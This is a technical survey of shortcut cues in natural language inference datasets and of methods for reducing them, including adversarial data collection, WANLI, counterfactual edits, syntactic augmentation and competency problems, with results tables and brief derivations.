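|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT-Large | several RoBERTa models | several RoBERTa models |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | the same, plus FEVER-NLI and round 1 | the same, plus round 2 |
| Training examples collected | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Confirmed model errors, share of all hypotheses | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
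| Average attempts per premise | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

FEVER-NLI is a fact-checking dataset converted to the inference format. Round 3 added premises from news, fiction, speech and how-to articles. On the Wikipedia premises alone, the error rate in that round was 6.9%. Models therefore became harder to fool, but the largest drop in error rate, between the first two rounds, coincided with the switch from BERT to the stronger RoBERTa.

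The test sets contain only confirmed errors. The training sets also include the attempts that failed to fool the model, and these make up most of the data.

### What the hypothesis still gives away

Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on different datasets, with and without the premise. The table gives accuracy on each test set. Guessing would score 33% on the three rounds.

| Training data and input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI matched |
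|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI, both sentences | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI, hypothesis only | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 71.8% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial NLI, both sentences | 71.3% | 43.3% | 43.0% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Adversarial NLI, hypothesis only | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% | 47.0% | 51.9% |

A model that learned the hypothesis cues of SNLI and MultiNLI does no better than guessing on the new test sets. This is largely because the researchers kept only test examples that the models in the loop got wrong. Those models had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, so they would usually have got a pair right if its hypothesis contained a familiar cue for the correct label.

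The training data was not selected this way. A hypothesis-only model trained on it gets 51.9% on MultiNLI, against 35% for always guessing the most frequent label, so some of the old cues still predict the label in the training data. The same model scores 8 to 18 points above chance on the Adversarial NLI test sets. Nie and colleagues suggest that people still put more negation into contradictions unless someone intervenes.

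In rounds 2 and 3, adding the premise to the input raises accuracy by only 0.7 and 1.5 points. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the test sets, because the model given both sentences scores 86.3% on MultiNLI and must have learned something about inference. This is a fair defence of the training data, but with gains this small, a score of 43% on these rounds is no evidence that a model has used the premise.

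Individual writing habits also affect scores. Part of the test set comes from workers who wrote nothing for the training set. Before training on Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa scored about 31% on both this part and the whole test set. Afterwards it scored 53.7% on the whole set but 49.7% on the examples from new workers. BERT has a similar gap of five points. RoBERTa's gap is nearly a fifth of its improvement, though Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible.

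### Effects on other test sets

Adding Adversarial NLI to the training data left accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI almost unchanged. The stress tests of Naik and colleagues measure how the added data affected particular weaknesses. This comparison used two RoBERTa models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER-NLI, one of which was also trained on Adversarial NLI.

| Test | Without Adversarial NLI | With Adversarial NLI |
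|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms (matched) | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| SNLI-hard | 84.5% | 84.7% |
| Negation (matched) | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Word overlap (matched) | 67.9% | 67.4% |

The paper lists negation and word overlap among the tests where the new data were particularly useful, but in these figures both shortcuts stayed about as strong as before. The large gain is in arithmetic. When a linguist labelled 500 development examples from each round, over 30% of those from the first two rounds involved numbers or quantities, often dates and ages. Writers had found a weakness that was easy to exploit, and training on their examples reduced it.

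Adding examples written to fool a model also did not reduce reliance on word overlap, as measured by HANS. In later experiments reported in *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), RoBERTa-large scored 78.1% on HANS after training on MultiNLI and 77.9% when Adversarial NLI was added.

### One model's quirks and the writers' habits

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting examples that a model gets wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. A new model can score well on such a test by making fewer errors than the model used to build it, or merely by making different errors, which the test doesn't include. The method also leaves out whatever the original model already handles, even if the task depends on it, so the data tends to be less diverse. Their argument concerns test sets,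 but a training set with the same gaps could also mislead a model.

The Adversarial NLI results show signs of this. BERT scores 0% on the round 1 test set by design, while RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets, scores 47.6%. When both models were trained on all the data, RoBERTa beat XLNet, another pretrained model, by six points on round 1 but lost to it by two and four points on rounds 2 and 3, whose examples were written to fool RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues found the same kind of penalty in filtered test sets. For this reason, *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls absolute scores on such tests meaningless as measures of a model's capabilities.

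Some of the errors that writers find are specific to one training run. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, studied reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by selecting words from a passage. They kept only questions that a given model got wrong, then retrained that model on the same data with a different random seed. The retrained BERT answered 19.7% of the questions exactly right and the retrained RoBERTa 15.7%. Using several models, as Nie and colleagues did after round 1, makes it harder for writers to exploit errors specific to one run, but they can still exploit weaknesses that the runs share.

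The best-controlled evidence on training data also comes from question answering. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions while trying to fool BERT, while trying to fool ELECTRA, or with no model. Each worker wrote five questions per passage, and those working against a model could double their pay if all five fooled it. Because assignment was random, differences between the datasets are due to the collection method and not to who wrote the questions.

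The researchers built two training sets from the BERT group's questions. One contained only questions that had fooled the model, and the other was a random sample of all the questions the group had written for the same passages. A third set came from workers who wrote questions without a model. All three sets had about 11,300 questions and the same number per passage. The table shows how often RoBERTa's answers exactly matched the reference answers on a selection of test sets after training on each set.

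| Test set | No model | BERT in the loop, random questions | BERT in the loop, only questions that fooled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartolo and colleagues' RoBERTa set (adversarial) | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| DROP (adversarial) | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| Natural Questions | 47.9% | 48.1% | 41.6% |
| SQuAD | 66.4% | 65.4% | 60.0% |
| NewsQA | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| TriviaQA | 47.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

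Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests but usually worsened them elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 out-of-distribution datasets when trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones, by more than 10 points on six of them. The exceptions include DROP, which was also built with a model in the loop.

Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT lowered performance on every non-adversarial set in the table. These questions have the biggest gaps in coverage. Among about 1,100 held-out questions of each kind, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random BERT-group questions and 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers who wanted the bonus learned to avoid them. Questions that needed numerical reasoning became more common, as in Adversarial NLI.

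Mixing in ordinary data repairs some of the damage. Bartolo and colleagues found that RoBERTa's score on SQuAD, measured by word overlap with the right answer (F1), fell from 82.8 to 72.1 when it trained on 10,000 questions written to fool RoBERTa instead of 10,000 ordinary ones. The drop was smaller when the questions were written to fool weaker models. It disappeared when they added the questions to the full SQuAD training set, though SQuAD was then no longer an out-of-distribution test. In the randomised study, adding 23,100 ordinary questions to the successful BERT-group questions still left RoBERTa nine points behind on TriviaQA.

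These results come from a single round of collection, and from question answering rather than natural language inference. Question answering has no hypothesis whose wording can reveal one of three labels, so the study cannot show how the method affects the shortcuts in SNLI.

### Twenty rounds

Supporters of the method reply that it should be tested over many rounds. If the model learns from each round's errors, writers can't keep exploiting the same weakness and have to find another, so the examples should gradually cover more of the task. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this on natural language inference in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make 20 rounds feasible, they used only ten premises, all paragraphs from old books, and two labels, entailed and not entailed.

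Three groups of workers wrote hypotheses. The first worked with no model, the second with a fixed RoBERTa model, and the third with a RoBERTa model that was trained on the group's data after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round. After other workers checked the labels, about 7,000 examples per group remained.

The test set had about 980 hypotheses on the same ten paragraphs. Three of the paper's authors and five other researchers wrote them without a model in the loop, so the test's design did not favour adversarial data. People scored 93.2% on it.

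For the first four rounds, training on examples written without a model gave the best results. By round 20, training on examples written to fool the updated model was ahead, with an accuracy of 84.4%. This was 26% fewer errors than training on examples written without a model, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for that method. Examples written to fool the fixed model gave results in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as one written without a model.

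The researchers trained ALBERT, a different pretrained model, on the final datasets to check whether the gain was specific to RoBERTa. They also measured two known shortcuts in each dataset.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT accuracy on the expert test | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of all examples not entailed | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
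| Share entailed when over 90% of the hypothesis's words are in the premise | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The order is the same for ALBERT, but the examples written against the updated model now prevent only 16% of the errors, so part of their advantage did depend on which model was in the loop. These examples also had the most varied vocabulary and were the least similar to one another, which answers the concern about diversity, at least for these premises.

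The overlap shortcut was much weaker in examples written against the updated model than in those written without a model, but the hypothesis-only shortcut was almost as strong. Always answering "not entailed" would be right for 58.5% of the examples written without a model and 54.6% of those written against the updated one. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis beats these baselines by about 17 and 15 points, respectively. High-overlap hypotheses were entailed about 13 points more often than hypotheses in general when written without a model, but only about 2 points more often when written against the updated one.

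Even so, training on any of the three datasets left accuracy on HANS and mismatched MultiNLI about the same as the starting model's. That model had already trained on more than a million pairs from SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER-NLI. Seven thousand examples about ten paragraphs, even with little overlap cue, were probably too few and too narrow to undo what it had learned. The experiment supports using repeated rounds to cover a fixed set of premises well. It is still unclear whether 20 rounds on thousands of premises would weaken a general shortcut, and testing this would be expensive.

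### Letting a language model write and people judge

Writers rely on habits partly because inventing sentences is hard. Liu and colleagues therefore had a language model write the examples and people judge them. They built WANLI (Worker-and-AI NLI) in four stages, starting from MultiNLI and a RoBERTa-large model trained on it.

1. Take a seed example from the most ambiguous quarter of MultiNLI, as measured by dataset cartography. Add the four examples with the same label whose representations in RoBERTa are closest to the seed's. These tend to need similar reasoning, even when the topics differ.
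2. Show all five to GPT-3 and have it write new pairs in the same pattern.
3. Discard obvious failures, such as copies, and keep the half of the rest that is most ambiguous for RoBERTa.
4. Have two crowd workers label each surviving pair. They may also revise it lightly or reject it.

In one seed example, the premise is that each part has a 5 percent chance of being free of defects, and the hypothesis is that each part has a 95 percent chance of having a defect. GPT-3 generated "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied", which uses the same reasoning with different content.

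The third stage needs a new measure, because cartography requires the correct label and these pairs have no confirmed label yet. Liu and colleagues compute the variability for every possible label and take the largest:

σᵢ = max over labels y of the standard deviation of pₑ(y | xᵢ) across epochs e.

A pair therefore counts as ambiguous if the saved versions of the model from different epochs disagree about any label.

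Workers revised only 3.5% of the 107,885 examples in the final dataset. Liu and colleagues discouraged heavier editing because workers given more freedom in the pilots had reintroduced the familiar cues.

| RoBERTa-large trained on | Training examples | HANS | Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.1% | 32.4% |
| MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI | 556,000 | 77.9% | 53.8% |
| MultiNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0% | 36.8% |
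| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3% | 41.1% |

The HANS result is the strongest evidence from this group of methods that new data can weaken the overlap shortcut. The paper gives only an average score for the entailed and non-entailed halves, but at 89.3%, neither half can be below 78.6%. Reif and Schwartz measured 56.5% on the non-entailed half for RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI, so the score on that half must have risen by more than 20 points, without severe over-correction on the entailed half. Adding MultiNLI back loses most of the gain, presumably because the model relearns the shortcut from that dataset's many easy examples.

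The gain on Adversarial NLI is harder to interpret. The RoBERTa models that its writers tried to fool had been trained on MultiNLI, so a RoBERTa model with the same training is at a disadvantage, and a model trained on other data may score higher just because it makes different errors, as Bowman and Dahl warned. The test also measures other skills along with inference, since an estimated 58% of its examples require outside knowledge or additional facts.

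WANLI still contains hypothesis cues. With balanced labels and equal training sizes, a simple hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI. A premise-only classifier scored 42.9% on WANLI. MultiNLI cannot have premise cues because each of its premises comes with all three labels. GPT-3's writing evidently has its own patterns that correlate with the labels.

Liu and colleagues could not afford to rebuild the dataset changing one stage at a time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on HANS comes from the ambiguous seeds, from GPT-3's wording, or from having people judge sentences instead of writing them.

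## Do counterfactual edits teach the model what the label depends on?

People who write whole sentences from scratch fall back on their habits, and counterfactual augmentation leaves them less room to do so. They change as few words as possible in an existing pair so that a different label becomes correct. *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference* (Yang, Hwang and So, 2024) gives the example of the premise "A man in a boom lift bucket welds", which entails the hypothesis "A man is working". Changing "man" to "woman" in the premise makes the pair a contradiction, and changing it to "person" makes the pair neutral.

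The hypothesis now occurs once with each label, so nothing in it helps predict the label. The same is true of every word in the premise except the one that changed. To get all three pairs right, a model has to compare that word with the hypothesis.

### What editing did to the hypothesis cues

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected counterfactual edits for SNLI. They sampled 2,500 pairs, with equal numbers of each label, and gave them to workers on Mechanical Turk. In one task, workers kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise to fit each of the two other labels. In another, they kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis. The researchers asked for coherent sentences and no unnecessary changes. Three other workers then checked each new pair, and the researchers settled any disagreement. About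 9% of the data failed this check.

Each original pair therefore has four edited versions. The training set has 1,666 originals and 6,664 edits, about 8,300 pairs in total. At 65 cents per edit and 15 cents per check, an edited pair cost a little over a dollar.

To find out whether the cue still predicts the label, the researchers trained a hypothesis-only recurrent network on different versions of the data.

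| Training data for the hypothesis-only model | Original SNLI pairs | Pairs with edited premises | Pairs with edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 34.7% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 69.0% | 15.4% | 53.2% |
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 60.2% | 20.5% | 46.6% |
| 8,300 original and edited pairs | 44.0% | 25.8% | 43.2% |

Kaushik and colleagues emphasise the fall from 69% to 44%, but part of that comes from having less data. With equal amounts of data, accuracy falls from 60.2% to 44.0%. This is a large reduction, but the model is still nine points above the baseline on ordinary SNLI, so the paper's claim that it does not do appreciably better than guessing is too strong. The results on edited premises are consistent with this. A model that guesses from the hypothesis scores below chance there because those test pairs combine each hypothesis with the two labels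 it did not originally have.

The remaining cue must come from the edited hypotheses. Of the five versions of each training pair, three share one hypothesis and carry all three labels, so a hypothesis-only model can learn nothing from them. The other two have hypotheses that were rewritten to fit a given label, and SNLI's original cues also came from people writing hypotheses to fit a label. If only the premises had been rewritten, each hypothesis would have appeared equally often with every label.

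BERT, which sees both sentences, scored 77.8% on ordinary SNLI and 44.6% on pairs with edited premises when trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Training it on the augmented set instead lowered the first score to 73.5% and raised the second to 64.6%. But the edited test pairs came from the same editing task as the edited training pairs, so the model may have learned how these workers edit without getting better at inference in general.

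### Against ordinary data of the same size

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested models trained on the augmented set on data that these workers had not written. They trained RoBERTa-base on three sets: the 8,300 original and edited pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 original pairs alone. They drew the ordinary set five times to control for luck in the sampling. They trained the model 20 times on each set, with random learning rates, batch sizes and seeds, and compared the median scores.

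On MultiNLI, training on the augmented set gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the ordinary pairs. The same was true for most of the stress tests and the NLI Diagnostics. On the negation stress test, however, the augmented set gave worse results than either the ordinary pairs or the originals alone, so adding 6,600 edited pairs had made the model less robust to a negation word. Accuracy on HANS stayed below 3% for all three sets, too low to distinguish between them.

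Huang and colleagues suggest that the gain over the originals comes from more varied wording. The augmented set has about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, twice as many as the originals but only 70% as many as an equally large set of ordinary pairs. An edited pair repeats most of an existing one, so it adds less new language than a fresh pair. Earlier research on collecting inference data found that editing takes workers as long as writing. If that holds here, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

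In these experiments, balancing most of the hypothesis cues was not enough to make a model generalise better than ordinary data would. The training sets were small and the edits came from one collection effort, so counterfactual pairs might still be useful under other conditions.

### When the edits miss part of the meaning

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the disappointing result by pointing out that an edit can leave other words that matter to the label unchanged. Suppose a premise describes a lady whose two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor who wants a contradiction may change "eating" to "drinking". Because the label changes while "two" stays the same, these examples make "two" look as irrelevant as any shortcut. But changing "two"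 to "three" would also have produced a contradiction, and a model that has learned to look only at verbs will miss it.

They make the argument exact with a linear model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two groups of features. The robust features x_r have mean y·μ_r in any data. The shortcut features x_s have mean y·μ_s in the training data but need not depend on y at test time. Let every feature have unit variance around its mean, and let μ_r and μ_s both have length 1. Least-squares regression on ordinary data then learns the weights

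ŵ = [μ_r/3, μ_s/3],

which rely on the shortcut as much as on the robust features. The ideal model ignores the shortcut: w_inv = [μ_r/2, 0].

A complete edit shifts the robust features by −2y·μ_r, which moves their mean to that of the opposite class, and leaves the shortcut feature x_s unchanged. In the combined original and edited data, x_s is then uncorrelated with the label, and regression learns exactly w_inv. This is the argument for counterfactual augmentation, which doesn't require anyone to know what the shortcut is.

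Now split the robust features into x_r1, which the editors change, and x_r2, which they don't. When the label flips, x_r2 stays put, just as x_s does. Regression gives both of them a weight of zero. Write m for ‖μ_r1‖², the share of the robust signal that the edits cover. The error is the mean squared difference from the ideal model's output on data where x_s says nothing about the label. For the model trained on ordinary data, this error is 1/6. For the model trained on incomplete edits, it is

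(1 − m) / (2(1 + m)),

which exceeds 1/6 whenever m is below 1/2. Joshi and He state a higher threshold, about 0.77, but their proof omits the correlation between x_r1 and x_r2, which exists because both follow the label. With the correlation included, the conclusion is weaker but still stands: edits that cover less than half of the robust signal do more harm than good.

For real sentences, they sorted the edits of Kaushik and colleagues into six types, such as replacing a word or inserting a phrase. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table shows average accuracy over five random samples of the data.

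| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.1% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 69.1% | 66.8% | 63.6% |
| Word replaced | 81.8% | 74.0% | 74.9% | 72.4% | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Words inserted | 71.1% | 79.0% | 71.7% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 68.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.2% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 70.4% |

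The results of training on insertions fit the theory, since accuracy rose by nearly eight points on other insertions and fell by nine on negation. The results for single-word replacements fit less well, because training on them raised accuracy on all six types, though most on their own. In the paper's main results, which rest on one sample, training on word replacements instead lowered accuracy by three to six points on each of the other five types. The losses mostly disappeared when edits made up only a tenth of 7,000 training pairs. There is good evidence that edits teach a model most about their own type, but the evidence that they reduce accuracy on other types depends on the type of edit and the amount of ordinary data used with them.

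Two further experiments by Joshi and He support the emphasis on variety. With the training set fixed at 1,400 pairs, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they mixed in more types of edit. When they enlarged the training set, edited data worked better than ordinary data only below about 2,000 pairs. Beyond that, additional ordinary pairs still contributed new material but additional edits apparently did not, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result at 8,300 pairs.

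A stronger pretrained model gained less from the edits. On MultiNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, the stronger model, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa can already learn from ordinary SNLI whatever it would learn from the edits.

### Edits that bring the shortcut back

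The failure on negation has a more specific cause. Joshi and He found that the edits increased the share of contradictions among pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word. An edit from Kaushik and colleagues' data shows how this can happen. The premise is "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. To get an entailment, a worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", which removed the "no". When workers turned an entailment into a contradiction, "no" was among the ten words they most often added to the hypothesis.

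Because "no" was part of the edit, the edit did nothing to separate it from the label. RoBERTa's accuracy on the negation stress test fell from 57.5% with ordinary data to 49.6% with edited data. On real MultiNLI pairs that have a negation word in the hypothesis but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. These pairs are better evidence that the shortcut itself grew stronger, because they lack the odd clause attached to the stress test examples.

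The overlap shortcut grew stronger in the data too. When over 90% of the words in a hypothesis also appear in the premise, the pair is more likely to be an entailment in the edited data than in the original data. Training on either kind of data gave under 10% accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS.

### Reversing the overlap shortcut by rule

If the shortcut is known, a program can generate the counterexamples that the training data lacks. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, did this for word overlap by swapping subjects and objects in MultiNLI sentences. Their best version discards the original premise, uses the original hypothesis in its place, and makes the swapped sentence the new hypothesis, labeled neutral. For example, it pairs "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this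 small collection". Some of these labels are wrong, because a sentence like "the buyer met the seller" probably does entail "the seller met the buyer".

"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" tests two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. Either pretraining never taught BERT the relevant syntax, or BERT knows the syntax but has seen too few inference examples that require it. If the second is right, a few examples of one construction should help with others. The paper adds 101, 405 or 1,215 inversions, which swap a sentence's subject and object, to the MultiNLI training data and trains BERT 15 times on each resulting set.

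| HANS heuristic and correct answer | No inversions | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, not entailed | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Lexical overlap, entailed | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| Subsequence, not entailed | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Subsequence, entailed | 99% | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Constituent, not entailed | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Constituent, entailed | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |

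With 405 inversions, about 0.1% of the training data, BERT became perfect on HANS pairs that swap subject and object. It also improved on constructions that the inversions did not contain. On non-entailed pairs with relative clauses, accuracy rose from 33% to 83% with the largest set. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. Training on randomly shuffled sentences with random labels did not produce these gains, so BERT had learned something about word order, not just to avoid predicting entailment when the words overlap.

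BERT had also become somewhat more likely to predict non-entailment regardless of the correct answer. For lexical overlap, average accuracy across the entailment and non-entailment cases rose from 62% to 75%, a real gain. For the subsequence heuristic, it rose only from 52% to 54%, so BERT had mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The clearest decline was on passives. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", but accuracy on such pairs fell from 100% to 67%. On passives where the answer is non-entailment, accuracy reached only 13%. Min and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT's pretraining may be too weak on passives for a few hundred examples to help.

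A less prominent result in the same paper suggests a partial remedy. After training with 405 added examples that mixed inversions with passive versions of sentences, some of them correctly labelled as entailments, the model scored 64% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and 92% on the entailed ones. The average of 78% is higher than the 74% from the same number of inversions alone. The over-correction was probably smaller because the added data included high-overlap pairs with both labels.

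### How many counterexamples does it take?

A few hundred examples may not always be enough. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020), Jha, Lovering and Pavlick investigated when they are, using artificial data they could fully control. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers. The correct label depended on a "strong" feature, such as whether the first number equals the last. A "weak" feature, the presence of the number 2, was easier to detect and represented the shortcut. The starting data had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither, so either feature predicted the label perfectly.

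They then added two kinds of counterexample, from none to 100,000 of each, and trained about 1,200 small recurrent networks.

- Weak-only examples have the shortcut but the negative label. In natural language inference, these would be pairs with full word overlap and no entailment, which templates can produce in any quantity.
- Strong-only examples have the positive label but no shortcut. These would be entailments with little word overlap, which usually need a human writer.

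Adding weak-only examples taught the networks not to answer "positive" just because a 2 was present. It had no significant effect on whether they recognised strong-only examples, so they could unlearn the shortcut without learning the rule that should replace it.

The number of weak-only examples needed depended on how hard the strong feature was to detect. When the strong feature was the presence of a 1, one weak-only example for every 10,000 sequences with both features was enough. When it was two equal neighbours anywhere in the sequence, even one weak-only example for every sequence with both features did not produce the right behaviour, unless the data also had very many strong-only examples. With ten strong-only examples or fewer, no number of weak-only examples helped the networks recognise the strong feature by itself.

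Adding a few strong-only examples could also do harm. As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000, or 1% of the data, accuracy on sequences with neither feature stayed flat or fell. The networks seemed to be replacing the rule "no 2 means negative" with "no 2 means positive", which is another shortcut. All the scores rose together only with larger numbers of strong-only examples.

These networks had no pretraining, which probably explains why BERT needed far fewer counterexamples. Pretraining had already made word order easy for BERT to detect, and MultiNLI has plenty of entailments without full word overlap. Passives would then be a feature that is still hard for it to detect. If so, no single number of counterexamples is right for every case, and a test that contains only the targeted kind of example will overstate the benefit.

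### Edits written by language models

The two main complaints about crowdsourced edits are that they are few and too alike. Having a language model write the edits could address both, and *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 for this purpose.

1. A parser splits the premise of an existing pair into phrases.
2. For each phrase in turn, the program blanks it out and asks GPT-3 to fill the gap so that a given new label becomes correct. The hypothesis doesn't change.
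3. Simple filters discard text copied from the prompt, and edits that rely on a negation word or on excessive overlap.
4. A DeBERTa model trained on inference compares the pair before and after the edit. For the new label l′, the original premise P, the edited premise P′ and the hypothesis H, it computes Δ = p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H). The edits that survive are those for which this shift is large.

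The last two steps address the earlier failures. The edit can't easily introduce negation. Because H is the same on both sides of the subtraction, a DeBERTa model that used only the hypothesis would produce no shift and reject everything. A cue that spans both sentences, such as moderate overlap, could still get through.

Chen and colleagues produced about 75,000 pairs this way. Crowd workers who labelled a sample of 510 without seeing the originals agreed with the intended label 83.1% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the human edits of Kaushik and colleagues. GPT-3 was worse at writing contradictions and often wrote neutral examples instead. Its edits were far more varied than the human ones, scoring 0.23 against 0.79 on a measure of how much the examples repeat one another's wording, where lower is better.

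The paper reports that models trained with these edits scored an average of six points higher on robustness tests, including the stress tests, than models trained without augmentation. They also scored two points higher on data from other distributions and were 10% more consistent between the two versions of an edited pair. These results are better than those for the crowdsourced edits. But because the baseline was unaugmented training, we don't know how much of the gain would have come from adding 75,000 ordinary pairs instead. The crowdsourced edits failed when compared with additional ordinary pairs.

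The same doubt applies to the edits that Yang and colleagues generated without a large language model. One of their methods copies a sentence, so that premise and hypothesis are identical, and then replaces a noun in the hypothesis using WordNet, a database of word relations. If the sentence is "The musician is rehearsing for his upcoming concert", replacing "musician" with "person" gives an entailment and replacing it with "guitarist" gives a neutral pair. Replacing it with "cowboy" is supposed to give a contradiction, but a cowboy can be a musician. In the other method, the language model T5 writes new sentences for each label, and a classifier discards those it labels with less than 90% confidence.

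Ordinary training treats an original and its edited versions as unrelated examples. Yang and colleagues also used the link between them, through a contrastive loss that pulls the model's representations of examples with the same label together and pushes those of edited versions with other labels away. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, by Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, had earlier proposed an extra training objective to exploit this link.

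Starting from the 1,700 original pairs, their full method raised RoBERTa-base from 51.5% to 59.6% on pairs with edited premises and from 58.5% to 70.5% on matched MultiNLI. The contrastive loss added less than a point on either, so nearly all of the gain came from the generated data. They did not test an equal amount of ordinary data, but the earlier BERT results allow a rough comparison. On pairs with edited premises, BERT-base scored 47.5% with this method, compared with 44.6% when Kaushik and colleagues trained it on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Adding generated edits therefore looks about as useful as collecting several times as many human-written pairs, and it is cheaper, but this does not show that the edits remove a shortcut that ordinary data would leave in place.

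Another option is to allow larger edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, let a language model rewrite more of the text, arguing that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. In some settings, their examples improved a sentiment classifier more than hand-written edits did. Larger edits add more new language, but they also change more words along with the label, and the model can learn any of those words as a new cue.

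### Edited pairs as tests

Most of these objections are weaker when the edits are used for testing. A test set doesn't have to teach a model every relevant feature, so having few edits is less of a problem. Huang and colleagues themselves recommend this use and point to contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020. To build a contrast set, researchers who know the task edit existing test examples by hand, usually to change the label. For most datasets, this took one to three minutes per example, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand.

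Like Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises, such pairs expose a model that relies on an unedited cue, because it will give both versions the same answer. Kaushik and colleagues' edited premises already do this. BERT trained on all of SNLI scored 90.4% on the original pairs but only 54.3% on those with edited premises.

The score still depends on who made the edits. BERT gained 20 points on this test after training on edits by the same workers, but Huang and colleagues found that the same training data gave RoBERTa no advantage on MultiNLI. A contrast set is therefore most informative about models that have not trained on similar edits, and it tests only the features that its editors thought to change.

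## Can any dataset be balanced until no shortcut is left?

Every method so far weakened some cues and left others in place. AFLite left a hypothesis-only signal in SNLI, for example, and crowdsourced edits balanced most hypothesis words but tied "no" more closely to contradiction. To know when such work is finished, researchers need a definition of a dataset without shortcuts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict one, under which no single feature of the input tells a model anything about the label:

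p(y | xᵢ) = 1/|Y| for every feature xᵢ and every label y,

where |Y| is the number of labels. In natural language inference, the pairs that contain any given word would then divide equally between the three labels. Gardner and colleagues call a task of this kind a competency problem.

Their reason is that context can reverse the effect of any word. In film reviews "amazing" usually goes with praise, but a competent reader knows that "not amazing" and a sarcastic "amazing" aren't praise. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how reviewers tend to write rather than how words combine into meanings. The idea is easier to accept for inference than for reviews, because an inference label describes a relation between two sentences, which one word can't determine.

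### Testing every word

The definition leads to a simple statistical test. Let n be the number of times a word occurs, p̂ the share of those occurrences that have a particular label, and p₀ the share expected without bias. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Suppose p₀ is one third and 45% of the examples containing some word are labeled neutral. If the word occurs 100 times, z is 0.117/0.047, or about 2.5. If it occurs 10,000 times, z is about 25. The bias is the same size, but in the larger dataset it can no longer plausibly be a coincidence.

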